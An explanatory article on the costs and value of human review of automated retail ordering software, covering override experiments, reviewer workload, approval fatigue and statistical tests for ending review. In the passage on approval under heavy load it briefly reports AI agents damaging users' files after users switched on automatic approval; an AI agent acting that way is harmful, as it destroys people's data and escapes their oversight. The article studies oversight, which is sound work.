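The adjustment adds its own variance, var(η), so it improves the forecast only if it offsets the software's errors enough for the last term to outweigh this addition. Suppose the software's errors have a standard deviation of 20 cases and the planner's adjustments have one of 10. If the two are unrelated, the variance rises from 400 to 500. The adjustments reduce the variance only if the correlation between them and the software's errors is below −0.25. At −0.2, the planner knows something about the errors, but the variance is still 420, so the forecast was better without the adjustment.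 In the 2025 experiment, the merchants' adjustments improved the forecast, adding about 2,361 to the variance and removing about 4,130.

### Why a better forecast may not raise profit

Many firms judge planners by forecast accuracy because it is easy to measure. Once demand is known, a firm can compare it with both the software's forecast and the planner's without running an experiment. The effect on profit is harder to measure because the store placed only one of the two possible orders, so the firm cannot see what the other would have earned. But a firm that uses accuracy as a substitute for profit can reach the wrong conclusion about whether review helps.

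One reason is that errors of the same size can have different costs. For the strawberry store, ordering one case too few costs $4, while ordering one too many costs $1. Some improvements in accuracy also don't change the order. A planner may correctly raise a forecast from 1,190 to 1,205 cases, but if the grower ships only in pallets of 50, the chain will probably order 1,200 either way.

Accuracy measures also usually give cheap and profitable products equal weight. In the experiment by Kesavan and colleagues, the average squared error for established products was 2.25 with merchants' adjustments and 2.26 without them. But the adjustments reduced the error by 0.55 for the more profitable half and increased it by 0.53 for the less profitable half, though neither change was statistically strong. The changes cancelled out in the average error but not in the financial results, because the more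 profitable half earned nearly all the money. A manager who looked only at the average error would have concluded that merchants added nothing to established products and might have stopped them from adjusting the profitable ones.

Forecast accuracy and profit both improved for new products when merchants could adjust the forecast. The average squared error for growth products fell from 5.98 to 2.35.

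Planners can also count the same risk twice. If the ordering rule already adds stock because an empty shelf is expensive, a planner who raises the forecast for the same reason will cause too much waste. If the rule sets that cost too low, the raised forecast could increase profit, but correcting the cost in the software would be better than relying on planners to inflate their forecasts.

### Testing every override, or only the doubtful ones

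*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on price changes at the online fashion retailer Zalando. They showed how much a result can depend on which overrides a trial includes. An algorithm set a discount for each garment in each country, and category managers could override it with a deeper one. The managers knew about fashion trends that were hard to put into data, but they applied the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could vary it.

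The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the commercial risk, the company tested only the half of the managers' discounts that it predicted would do worst, based on the expected profit margin at each price. It blocked a random share of these discounts without the managers' knowledge. Blocking raised prices by about 30%, reduced revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is so large partly because profit on these products was low to begin with. When the researchers split the products into two groups, one group was losing money under the managers' discounts.

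The second experiment blocked discounts regardless of their predicted quality, across about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. About 7% of the product and country combinations had an approved discount that a manager had proposed. For those combinations, blocking the discounts reduced revenue by 38% and had no statistically clear effect on profit overall. The effect on profit again depended on predicted quality. Blocking the half of the discounts with better predicted quality reduced profit by 32%, while blocking the other half had no clear effect.

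Two weeks may also be too short to judge a discount. A manager who cuts the price of winter boots in January may be trying to avoid unsold stock in March, and a trial that ends in January would miss that benefit. Even so, the two experiments show why a firm should not test review only where it already expects planners to do badly. The 2020 car-parts experiment has a similar limit, because it included only products the software had selected for removal.

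### What planners' everyday overrides reveal

Sometimes planners disagree with the software because it is designed for the wrong goal. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 combinations of item and store at five supermarkets. Store managers regularly moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. The replenishment system did not account for the cost of handling goods in the store or the extra sales that fuller shelves might bring. The managers' changes suggested that they considered both.

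The researchers then used the managers' behaviour to build a method for correcting the system's orders. It spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with similar levels of stock. As with the grower's hail damage, a firm can often put a recurring reason for overrides into the software instead of keeping a reviewer to apply it. The *Management Science* editors also cite work on warehouse packing by Sun and colleagues (2022) as evidence that improving an algorithm can reduce people's reluctance to follow it.

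Planners' adjustments look less useful in larger collections of forecasts. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Downward changes usually helped, especially large ones, but upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and planners often seemed to react to irrelevant cues. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes a study of 30 million forecasts from an AI provider and a European grocer. Planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average, which the article attributes partly to optimism.

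These studies are evidence against the idea that planners usually intervene because they know something the system doesn't. They measured accuracy, so they do not show whether the planners lost money. A few well-chosen changes to profitable products could offset the losses from many poor ones.

Pressure from other people can also distort review. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports on another study of stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer. Managers overrode the model in about 48% of decisions, and roughly four out of five of those overrides (38% of all decisions) were probably mistakes. They did better with new parts and parts with volatile demand. Their overrides cut stock 7% of the time for company-owned stores and 37% of the time for independent stores, whose owners worried more about cash. The cuts at independent stores often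 removed parts that would probably have sold. The study did not assign overrides at random, and a part that fails to sell may still have been worth stocking. But the managers' knowledge of car parts doesn't easily explain the gap between the two kinds of store.

Planners may also intervene at the wrong times. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment on store orders, describes a "compliance trap". Store managers' overrides were worst when the system's recommendations were most precise, and managers were more likely to comply when demand was hard to forecast and their judgement would have been most valuable. The researchers suggest that managers trust themselves with easy decisions and the system with difficult ones.

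McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* They combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one, and found that people made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved. Both findings could be true, since a planner may notice that a system is getting better over the months and still misjudge which of today's orders need adjusting. People also reacted more strongly to errors from systems labelled as AI, even when performance was identical. A firm that replaces its forecasting software should therefore measure the value of review again, because its planners may change their behaviour too.

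### Signs that a reviewer adds value

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether review is worth its cost. Until a firm has run one, it can look for clues in its log.

| Sign that a reviewer adds value | What to look for | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Profit falls when chance cancels the overrides | A trial that covers all kinds of override | Huelden and colleagues; Kesavan and Kushwaha |
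| The reviewer knows something the software does not | Specific reasons, such as a supplier's warning or a local event | Balakrishnan and colleagues; *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* |
| The products are new | Higher profit from overrides on products with little sales history | Kesavan and Kushwaha; Kesavan and colleagues |
| The products earn a lot | Gains on the most profitable lines, even if average accuracy stays the same | Kesavan and colleagues |
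| The software ignores a real cost | Repeated changes for the same sound reason, until the firm adds it to the software | Van Donselaar and colleagues |
| The reviewer leaves ordinary orders alone | Few small, routine changes, and no habit of raising every forecast | Fildes and colleagues; Balakrishnan and colleagues |
| Nobody is pressing for a particular answer | Similar overrides for similar stores, whoever owns them | FM magazine |

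## What continued review costs

Review by planners can improve orders and still cost more than the improvements are worth. The most visible cost is the planners' time. Review also delays orders, and it allows planners to replace some correct recommendations with worse ones. When planners have too many orders to review, they can end up approving them automatically, leaving the firm paying for review that no longer protects it from errors.

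The following example is invented. A distributor's software proposes 10,000 order lines a week, and planners check every line before it goes to the supplier. Each check takes two minutes on average, and an hour of a planner's time costs $45, so review costs $15,000 a week. The planners change 400 lines. Of those changes, 180 gain $60 each and 220 lose $30 each, for a net gain of $4,200. The software also makes about one serious error a week, such as ordering in pallets instead of cases, which would cost $20,000 if missed. Planners catch 60% of these errors, which saves an average of $12,000 a week. The total benefit of review is $16,200 a week, $1,200 more than it costs.

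Then the distributor adds a hard limit on order quantity that blocks 80% of serious errors. One error now gets past the limit every five weeks. If planners still catch 60% of those, their catches are worth $2,400 a week, and review costs $8,400 a week more than it saves. The planners are as good as they were before, but the limit now blocks most of the errors they used to catch.

### Staff time, delay and harmful overrides

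The ordering system can usually record when a planner opens a line and when they approve it. The time between the two overstates the review time if the planner goes to lunch with a line open, and understates it if they phone the supplier first, so somebody should also watch a few planners work. An average of two minutes a line could mean 90 seconds on each of the 9,600 lines that planners approve unchanged and 14 minutes on each of the 400 they change. Reviewing the unchanged lines would then account for 72% of the cost.

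The hourly figure should include benefits and other employment costs as well as the wage. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a study of when automation pays, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) multiply US wages by about 1.45 to account for these costs. If the distributor's $45 is only the wage, an hour of review costs about $65. At that rate, review costs $21,700 a week and loses $5,500, even without the hard limit.

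A system's accuracy is a poor predictor of how many hours of review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At the distributor, that difference would mean reviewing 960 more lines a week, at a cost of $1,440.

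Delay is harder to price. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to work that waits for human attention:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per task

Here ρ is the share of the team's capacity that the work uses, and c² measures how much task times vary. The first factor grows quickly as the team gets busier, from 4 when planners are busy 80% of the time to 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. A firm that cuts its planning team until planners are busy 95% of the time instead of 80% may therefore save a little on wages but make orders wait almost five times as long.

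The formula assumes that work arrives at random, but ordering software often produces a day's orders overnight. Suppose the distributor's 2,000 daily lines appear at 8 a.m. and ten planners share them. By noon they have cleared 1,200. If suppliers stop taking orders at noon, the other 800 lines wait until the next day. If a day's delay costs 50 cents a line, that comes to $2,000 over a five-day week, more than the whole gain from review. The distributor could estimate the cost of a day's delay by comparing shortages and express freight on lines that just missed the deadline with those on similar lines that just made it. If it already holds extra stock to allow for the slower orders, the cost of that stock counts too.

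Errors that reviewers miss also create more work later, often for the same people. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, a task takes an hour by hand and checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain errors that slip through and need long repairs. Average human time falls to 51 minutes, yet tasks wait longer than under manual work because they queue behind the occasional long repair. Waits are shorter only if the manual team would have been busy more than about 76% of the time. These numbers are assumed, not measured, but the example shows why a firm should include time spent on returns and supplier disputes when it calculates how much work its software saves.

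The 220 harmful overrides cost the distributor $6,600 a week. A real firm would need a randomised trial of its own planners to estimate that figure. If overrides lost the distributor $4,200 a week instead of gaining that amount, it would lose $7,200 a week on review, even without the limit.

### Approval under heavy load

*Human-on-the-Hook*, an article by the management consultancy Horváth, describes planners who face hundreds of recommendations a day and approve them almost automatically, because checking one takes more effort than accepting it. The article offers no data, but experiments in other settings support part of its account.

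In *Algorithm Reliance*, a laboratory experiment by Snyder, Keppler and Leider, participants serving a stream of customers followed an algorithm's advice more when customers arrived faster. Those with both a heavy load and the better of two algorithms increasingly defaulted to its advice as the session went on. The task was recommending jokes, so a bad choice mattered much less than a bad supply chain order would. Following good advice more often is not a failure, because people with the better algorithm made better recommendations than people with none.

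The distributor needs to know whether busy planners let through more of the software's mistakes, and the evidence on that is weaker. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs, displayed for two, five or ten seconds, showed the same person. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a system they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final one. They switched answers on 17.7% of the two-second trials and 14.8% of the ten-second trials. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced their accuracy at every speed, by 44% at two seconds and 31% at ten. The difference between those two falls was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a real difference. Final accuracy averaged 79%,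 well below the system's 92.3%.

Another experiment, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found a clearer effect. People had to resolve conflicts that an automated system had missed, and they were 1.75 times less likely to do so for each one-point rise in their own workload rating. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one older study that found people depended more on automation under time pressure and another that found they depended on it less.

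Most participants in such experiments have no professional stake in the task, which may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks similar to their usual work. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. Those radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in their last 40 cases, while the distributor's planners see one serious error in 10,000 lines, which probably makes it harder for them to stay alert.

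The design of the review screen, like the load, affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, much as a planner has to enter a new quantity, rejected fewer figures and let more wrong ones through. The effect was small, and overall accuracy did not suffer because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. If the distributor's planners caught 31% of serious errors instead of 60%, review would lose $4,600 a week without the limit.

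Better information can raise the catch rate. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people decided whether to approve requests from AI agents. They approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt and 24% when they saw a fuller account of the consequences. With the fuller account, they also approved fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%. If the distributor's reviewers had the same catch rates, review would lose $1,800 a week with the ordinary prompt (45% caught) and gain $4,400 a week with the fuller account (76% caught), provided that the fuller account took no longer to read and did not lead to more harmful overrides.

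Reviewers who get too many requests may stop looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they do not show how often automatic approval does harm. A planner who selects 300 lines and clicks "approve all" is doing much the same thing as those users. A manager who sees only the approvals could mistake them for confidence in the software. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that when software developers approve repeatedly, the reason may instead be habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

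Skipping checks can also be a sensible response to a queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, an item is worth checking only if its chance of containing an error exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of an hour of checking ÷ (speed at which checking finds errors × loss if an error escapes)

They value an hour of checking by the delay it imposes on everything else in the queue. With the $45 wage cost instead, and a two-minute check that finds 60% of errors, the distributor's threshold for serious errors is about 1 in 12,000. The average line, with a risk of 1 in 10,000, only just qualifies for review. Behind the hard limit, the risk is 1 in 50,000, so the line does not qualify unless an ordinary improvement is likely. In a busy season, an hour of a planner's time is more valuable, so the threshold rises and planners check less. Promotions and new suppliers might also make orders riskier then,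 in which case planners would check less just when errors become more common.

Suppose that, in a peak week in the same model, orders double to 20,000 lines and serious errors double with them, but the planners work the same hours. They now have one minute per line. The catch rate falls from 60% to 37%, rather than halving to 30%, because the first minute of a check finds more errors than the second. The expected loss from serious errors that escape rises from $8,000 to about $25,000. The wage bill stays at $15,000, so review would look twice as efficient to a manager who tracks cost per line.

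### Which inputs decide the result

The distributor can test its estimate by changing one input at a time and finding the value at which review exactly pays for itself.

| Input | Assumed value | Break-even without the hard limit | Break-even with the hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per line | 2 minutes | 2 minutes 10 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Cost of an hour | $45 | $48.60 | $19.80 |
| Weekly net gain from ordinary overrides | $4,200 | $3,000 | $12,600 |
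| Serious errors a week, before any limit | 1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Loss from each serious error | $20,000 | $18,000 | $90,000 |
| Share of serious errors that planners catch | 60% | 54% | None; even 100% is too few |

Without the limit, small differences in almost any input can change the answer. Adding ten seconds of review a line, or 12 cents in delay costs, would eliminate the gain. The distributor cannot know its inputs that precisely. If serious errors occur at random about once a week, the distributor would have to count them for some 400 weeks, nearly eight years, to estimate the rate to within 0.1 a week. An estimated gain of $1,200 is therefore too uncertain to justify either keeping review or ending it.

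With the limit, the conclusion that review loses money is much safer, because several inputs would have to be badly wrong to reverse it. The most doubtful assumption is that planners catch 60% of the errors that get past the limit. The true share is probably lower, because the limit already stops the absurd quantities that a tired planner would notice. Even if planners caught every remaining error, review would still lose $6,800 a week. A limit that blocked only 10% of serious errors would be enough to eliminate review's original gain.

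The limit itself costs money because it will stop some legitimate orders. If it blocks 100 a week and each takes ten minutes to release, that adds $750 a week, whether or not planners review the rest. The distributor should also consider how large a single loss could be. One $400,000 error every 20 weeks costs the same on average as one $20,000 error a week, but the larger error might ruin a small firm, which could reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

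### The costs of removing review

Ending review behind the hard limit would save the distributor $8,400 a week before paying for any replacement. Suppose, again using invented figures, that one planner works full time watching spending, shortages and faults in the data, at $1,800 a week. Others spend ten minutes checking each line in a weekly audit sample of 200, at $1,500. Eight planners also spend two hours a week calculating orders without the software, so that they can take over if it fails, at $720. Together these cost $4,020 a week, which reduces the saving by about half, to $4,380.

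The $8,400 already allows for the serious errors that planners would have caught and the ordinary orders they would have improved, so subtracting those again would count them twice. But it may not allow for faults that repeat. A planner who spots a wrong pack size can have the product record corrected, which also protects next week's orders. Without that planner, the fault might continue until a warehouse receives too much stock. The distributor can estimate this cost by reviewing its last few data faults and judging how long each would have lasted if nobody had read the orders.

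Lost skill is the hardest cost to estimate, because it shows only when the software fails and people have to order by hand. Removing review is not its only cause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who face too many approval requests may stop scrutinising them and eventually lose the knowledge they need for oversight. Planners who click through 10,000 lines a week may already be losing their skill, so the firm should compare removal with review as its planners actually do it.

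Ending review saves money only if the firm stops paying the planners for those hours or gives them more useful work. The distributor's 333 hours of weekly review amount to just over eight full-time jobs. If it keeps all eight people and gives them work worth $20 an hour, it recovers less than half of the $15,000 weekly wage bill. Negotiating with suppliers or correcting product records might be worth more than $45 an hour, in which case the wage bill understates the cost of review.

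### Partial automation in the long run

The distributor does not have to choose between checking every line and checking none. It could also pay for software good enough to handle most of the work and leave the rest to people. Li and colleagues model this choice. In their model, each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so it is often cheapest to automate part of a task and stop. A simplified version of the firm's cost is:

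total cost = L × [d × (1 − r) + (1 − d)] + S

L is the cost of doing the whole task by hand, d is the share of the task that AI could do in principle, r is the proportion of that share that the chosen system takes over, and S is the cost of the system. Greater accuracy raises both r and S. The firm should keep improving accuracy until the next gain would cost more than the labour it saves.

Suppose software could in principle do all the review work that the distributor pays $780,000 a year for, so that d is 1. The system costs below are invented.

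| Share of labour replaced | Extra labour saved a year | Extra system cost a year | Extra cost per firm if 20 firms share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From none to 80% | $624,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| From 80% to 95% | $117,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| From 95% to 100% | $39,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 |

A distributor that builds its own system should stop at 80% automation, because the next step costs $200,000 and saves only $117,000. If 20 distributors share one system, every step saves more than it costs, so full automation is cheapest.

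Li and colleagues estimate how much labour an AI system of a given accuracy replaces by measuring how much uncertainty it removes. If a biologist has to identify an animal from 500 species and the software narrows the list to five, the biologist only has to choose among those five. They assume that working time falls in proportion to the remaining uncertainty, and they count a task as fully automated once the software reaches the accuracy that people normally achieve.

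The researchers calibrated the model for computer vision, the recognition of objects and conditions in images. They trained a vision model under 80 settings to see how accuracy improved with data, training time and model size. They also surveyed 3,778 people about normal error rates at work and applied the results to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations. The returns to extra effort fell steeply. On a simple two-way choice, such as whether a part is defective, a small system replaced 80% of the labour. Four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large raised that to only 91%.

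When each firm had to build its own system, about 11% of the work that computer vision could do, measured by labour cost, was cheaper to automate. Partial automation accounted for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. The other 89% was cheaper to leave to people, mostly because a single firm could not recover the fixed cost of development.

Sharing a system among firms reverses this result. If one system served every firm in the economy that did the same task, automation would be cost-effective for 99.6% of that labour cost, with full automation alone accounting for 95.8%. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, but sharing only among firms in the same narrow industry still brings the total to 96.7%. The paper concludes that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, which fits firms that build their own systems. Where many firms can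 buy the same service, however, its results favour full automation for most of the visual work it covers.

Choosing an order quantity is not a vision task, so neither percentage applies directly to the distributor. The model's engineering costs are closer to its business, because Li and colleagues took them from an IBM forecasting project. Adjusted to 2024 prices, they are $2.14 million to build a system and $295,000 a year to maintain it. Over five years that is about $3.6 million, before data and computing, while the distributor's review would cost $3.9 million. If the distributor built such a system alone, it would barely save money even if the system replaced everything the planners do. If it split the cost equally with nine similar firms, its share would be easy to justify. Better coding tools have probably lowered engineering costs since then, which also favours more automation.

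The model includes only savings in labour, and the paper leaves the cost of errors to future work. A cheap shared system could therefore look ideal by this measure and still place a $20,000 order in the wrong unit. The model also doesn't support checking everything the software produces. In the model, people do the part of the task that the software leaves unfinished, whereas the distributor's planners spend most of their time rereading lines they approve unchanged.

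## How much evidence is enough to remove review

The distributor would save $4,380 a week by ending review behind its hard limit if serious errors get past the limit only once in 50,000 order lines, as assumed here. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, ending review would cost $5,220 a week more than keeping it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using data on an AI agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. The distributor has to work out how much data it needs and what kind.

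### Three meanings of confidence

Only a test showing that ordering software has a low error rate can justify ending human review. A manager who says they are "confident" in the software may mean that it has passed such a test, but they may also mean that it gave a particular order a high score or that the planners trust it.

Statistical confidence describes how unlikely bad software would be to pass a test. If 30,000 independent order lines contain no serious errors, the distributor can say with 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below 1 in 10,000, because software with that rate or a worse one would have at most a 5% chance of producing no serious errors. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that calculating that chance requires Bayesian methods, which start from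 a "prior", a description of how likely each error rate seemed before the test, and update it with the results.

A confidence score is a model's estimate of the chance that one output is right. It is useful only if somebody checks it against outcomes. If a model scores 5,000 orders at 99%, about 50 should turn out to be wrong. If 100 do, the scores are too high. Even accurate scores of 99% would leave one order in 100 wrong, and that rate is little help in judging whether serious errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000. A model can also give a wrong quantity a high score if the product record lists the wrong pack size. With language models, the probability assigned to the next words does not measure whether they are true, a problem that Drapeau (2026) describes for medicine makers in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*.

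Staff trust is the weakest evidence of the three. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes giving an AI agent more autonomy as people correct it less often, but acknowledges that a low correction rate can also mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Trust also often rests on very few cases. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that ten approvals without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. A planner's distrust of the software is worth investigating because the planner may have found a real fault, but the firm still has to measure how often that fault occurs.

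### From the present process to a live trial

A firm can collect the evidence in six steps:

1. Define the decisions that the test covers: which products, suppliers and order sizes, which version of the software, and which hard limits.
2. Measure how well the present process works, with the software and the planners together.
3. Fix the acceptance criteria, which are the results that the software must reach before the firm reduces review.
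4. Run the software in shadow, so that it makes decisions on live data without acting on them.
5. Check the results separately for subgroups such as new products, promotions and small suppliers.
6. Let a random share of decisions take effect without review, and compare them with reviewed ones.

The first step is to define a serious error, for example as any order wrong by more than $10,000 worth of goods. Without a definition, people will argue afterwards about whether a bad order counts.

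Firms often lack evidence for the second step. Drapeau writes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. The distributor's log shows which recommendations planners changed, but not the errors they missed. To find those, the distributor can plant known errors among the day's orders and block them before they reach a supplier. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, credits human oversight only if somebody has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload. For high-consequence uses, it also doesn't count overseers' measurements of themselves. If planners catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones, since obvious errors such as absurd quantities would overstate the catch rate.

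The distributor should fix its criteria before testing, because otherwise it could keep testing until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose the software's true rate of serious errors is 1 in 10,000 lines, which the distributor considers too high. If the distributor restarts the count after every error, it will reach 30,000 clean lines in a row after 190,000 lines on average, or 19 weeks, even though the software never improves. The criteria should state how many lines the test will cover and how many errors it allows. If the software fails and somebody repairs it, the next test should use new lines, and the report should mention the failed test.

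Shadow running here means that the software's decision goes only into a log. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) uses "shadow mode" differently, for an arrangement in which the agent proposes and a person decides, which is ordinary review. The distributor's software already proposes every order, so the distributor can log each original recommendation and treat it as the order the software would have placed. For at least a sample of lines, planners should choose a quantity before they see the recommendation, since it may anchor their judgment.

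The distributor has to count errors in the software's original recommendations, including those that planners corrected. If it counts only errors in approved orders, a clean record may reflect the planners' accuracy rather than the software's, as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* warns. Planners can also be wrong, whether they reject a recommendation or approve it, so later sales and deliveries are a better test than whether the planner agreed.

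Shadow running can't show how the software performs when its own orders are carried out. If the software would have ordered 9 cases and the planner orders 12, the next day's calculation starts from the stock that the planner's order created, so the software never has to correct a shortage it caused. A live trial can show how it performs then, and whether suppliers and stores react differently. During that trial, hard limits should stay in force and planners should keep checking the riskiest orders.

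### How many order lines a test needs

If each line independently has a chance ε of a serious error, the chance that n lines contain none is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives about 3/n, the highest error rate that is still plausible after n clean lines. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report operations without complications. To show that serious errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000, the distributor needs about 30,000 clean lines, or three weeks of orders. A stricter convention uses 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n and the number of clean lines needed to about 37,000. *R-BED* uses the stricter convention when it gives an upper bound of 6% after 60 clean runs. The criteria should state which convention applies.

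The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every serious error. If planners notice only 60%, the distributor must test 30,000/0.6 = 50,000 lines without a detected error, which takes five weeks. If the approved orders are actually sent, some of the missed errors will be discovered when the goods arrive, so the distributor should wait for deliveries before it closes the count. A longer test does not help with types of error that planners never notice. If they notice every mistyped quantity but no wrong pack sizes, testing 50,000 lines provides no evidence about pack sizes.

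Good software can easily fail this test. Suppose that the software and its hard limit really do let through only 1 serious error in 50,000 lines, five times better than required. In 50,000 lines the distributor should expect one error and a 60% chance of noticing it. The chance of detecting none is about 55%, so the test would reject this system almost half the time. Allowing a few detected errors makes the test fairer, but it then has to be longer to remain equally strict:

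| Detected serious errors allowed | Lines needed | Weeks | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1 in 50,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 5 | 55% |
| 1 | 79,000 | 8 | 75% |
| 2 | 105,000 | 10.5 | 87% |
| 3 | 129,000 | 13 | 93% |

In every row, a system with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing. The longer tests are probably worth the wait. Three extra weeks of review cost the distributor about $13,000 in delayed savings, but raising the chance of passing from 55% to 75% is worth about $46,000 if a failed test means another year of review and $228,000 in lost savings.

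The distributor can't run the test long enough to rule out much rarer errors. To show that an error occurs less than once in a million lines, it would need 3 million clean lines, which would take 300 weeks, even if it noticed every error. It will have replaced the software long before then. Strong evidence from before the test can sometimes reduce the number of clean lines needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how Bayesian methods could reduce the test driving needed for a self-driving car to a feasible amount, if developers already have good grounds for confidence in the car. The distributor might have such grounds if it has used the same formula for ten years, but not if it has just bought a new model.

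*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) objects more broadly that testing before deployment cannot cover every failure of a flexible agent, because nobody can list all the sequences of actions it might take. The paper concludes that people must supervise the agent while it runs. This objection has less force for software whose only output is a quantity, though tests can still miss unusual combinations of data. For errors too rare to test, the firm needs a hard limit that keeps the loss bearable or, if no limit can, continued review. Even then, review is not always worth its price. It costs the distributor $1.50 a line and catches 60% of serious errors, so an error that occurs once in a million lines would have to cost at least $2.5 million to justify review by itself.

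### Testing subgroups

A low overall error rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If 500 of the distributor's 10,000 weekly lines are promotions, a test of 30,000 lines includes only 1,500 of them. Even if the test finds no serious errors, the rate for promotions could still be 1 in 500, or one serious error a week.

Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a real case in which a drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk posed by manufacturing problems, and its quality team approved each rating. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it didn't find words such as "sterile", so it rated every problem medium or low, although some should have been high. Each rating looked plausible by itself, so the quality team noticed the error only when a periodic review compared several months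 of ratings.

Testing each subgroup as strictly as the whole may take too long. Showing that serious errors in promotions are rarer than 1 in 10,000 would take 60 weeks, even if planners caught every error. The distributor could accept a looser limit of 1 in 1,000, which would take six weeks to show if planners caught every error and ten if they caught 60%. At that limit, there might be a serious error in promotions every two weeks. The distributor could also add cases by running the software on past promotions, as long as the developers did not use the same data to build it. Or it could keep reviewing promotions, at a cost of only $750 a week, and end review elsewhere.

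Splitting the data also gives bad software more chances to pass. If five subgroups each have an error rate exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. The distributor should therefore choose its subgroups before the test rather than pick the ones that look clean afterwards.

### Errors with a shared cause

The sample sizes above assume that errors are independent, so that one error doesn't make another more likely. Ordering errors often aren't independent. For example, one bad pack-size update can cause errors in many orders. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives other reasons why failures cluster: a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state, or the conditions that caused it can persist.

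Their calculations use a model with two quantities. The chance that any one case fails is x, and the chance that a failure is followed by another is λ. The chance that n cases in a row all succeed is:

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, errors are independent, and software with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing a test of 30,000 lines. If λ is 0.99, errors come in runs averaging 100 lines. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, but a run begins only about once in a million lines, so the same software has a 97% chance of passing. To rule out that error rate, the distributor would need about 3 million clean lines, the same number needed to rule out independent errors at a rate of 1 in a million.

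Even a small suspicion that failures cluster can limit how much confidence a clean record supports. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considered a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, which assessors had used for a backup safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They imagined assessors who saw a 5% chance that failures cluster and a 5% chance that failures are spread more evenly than if they were independent, and calculated the lowest confidence in the target consistent with those beliefs. At first it was close to the confidence of someone who assumed independence, but as clean results accumulated, it rose more slowly, peaked and then fell towards zero. The suspicion of clustering caused the decline, since the possibility of evenly spread failures had no noticeable effect.

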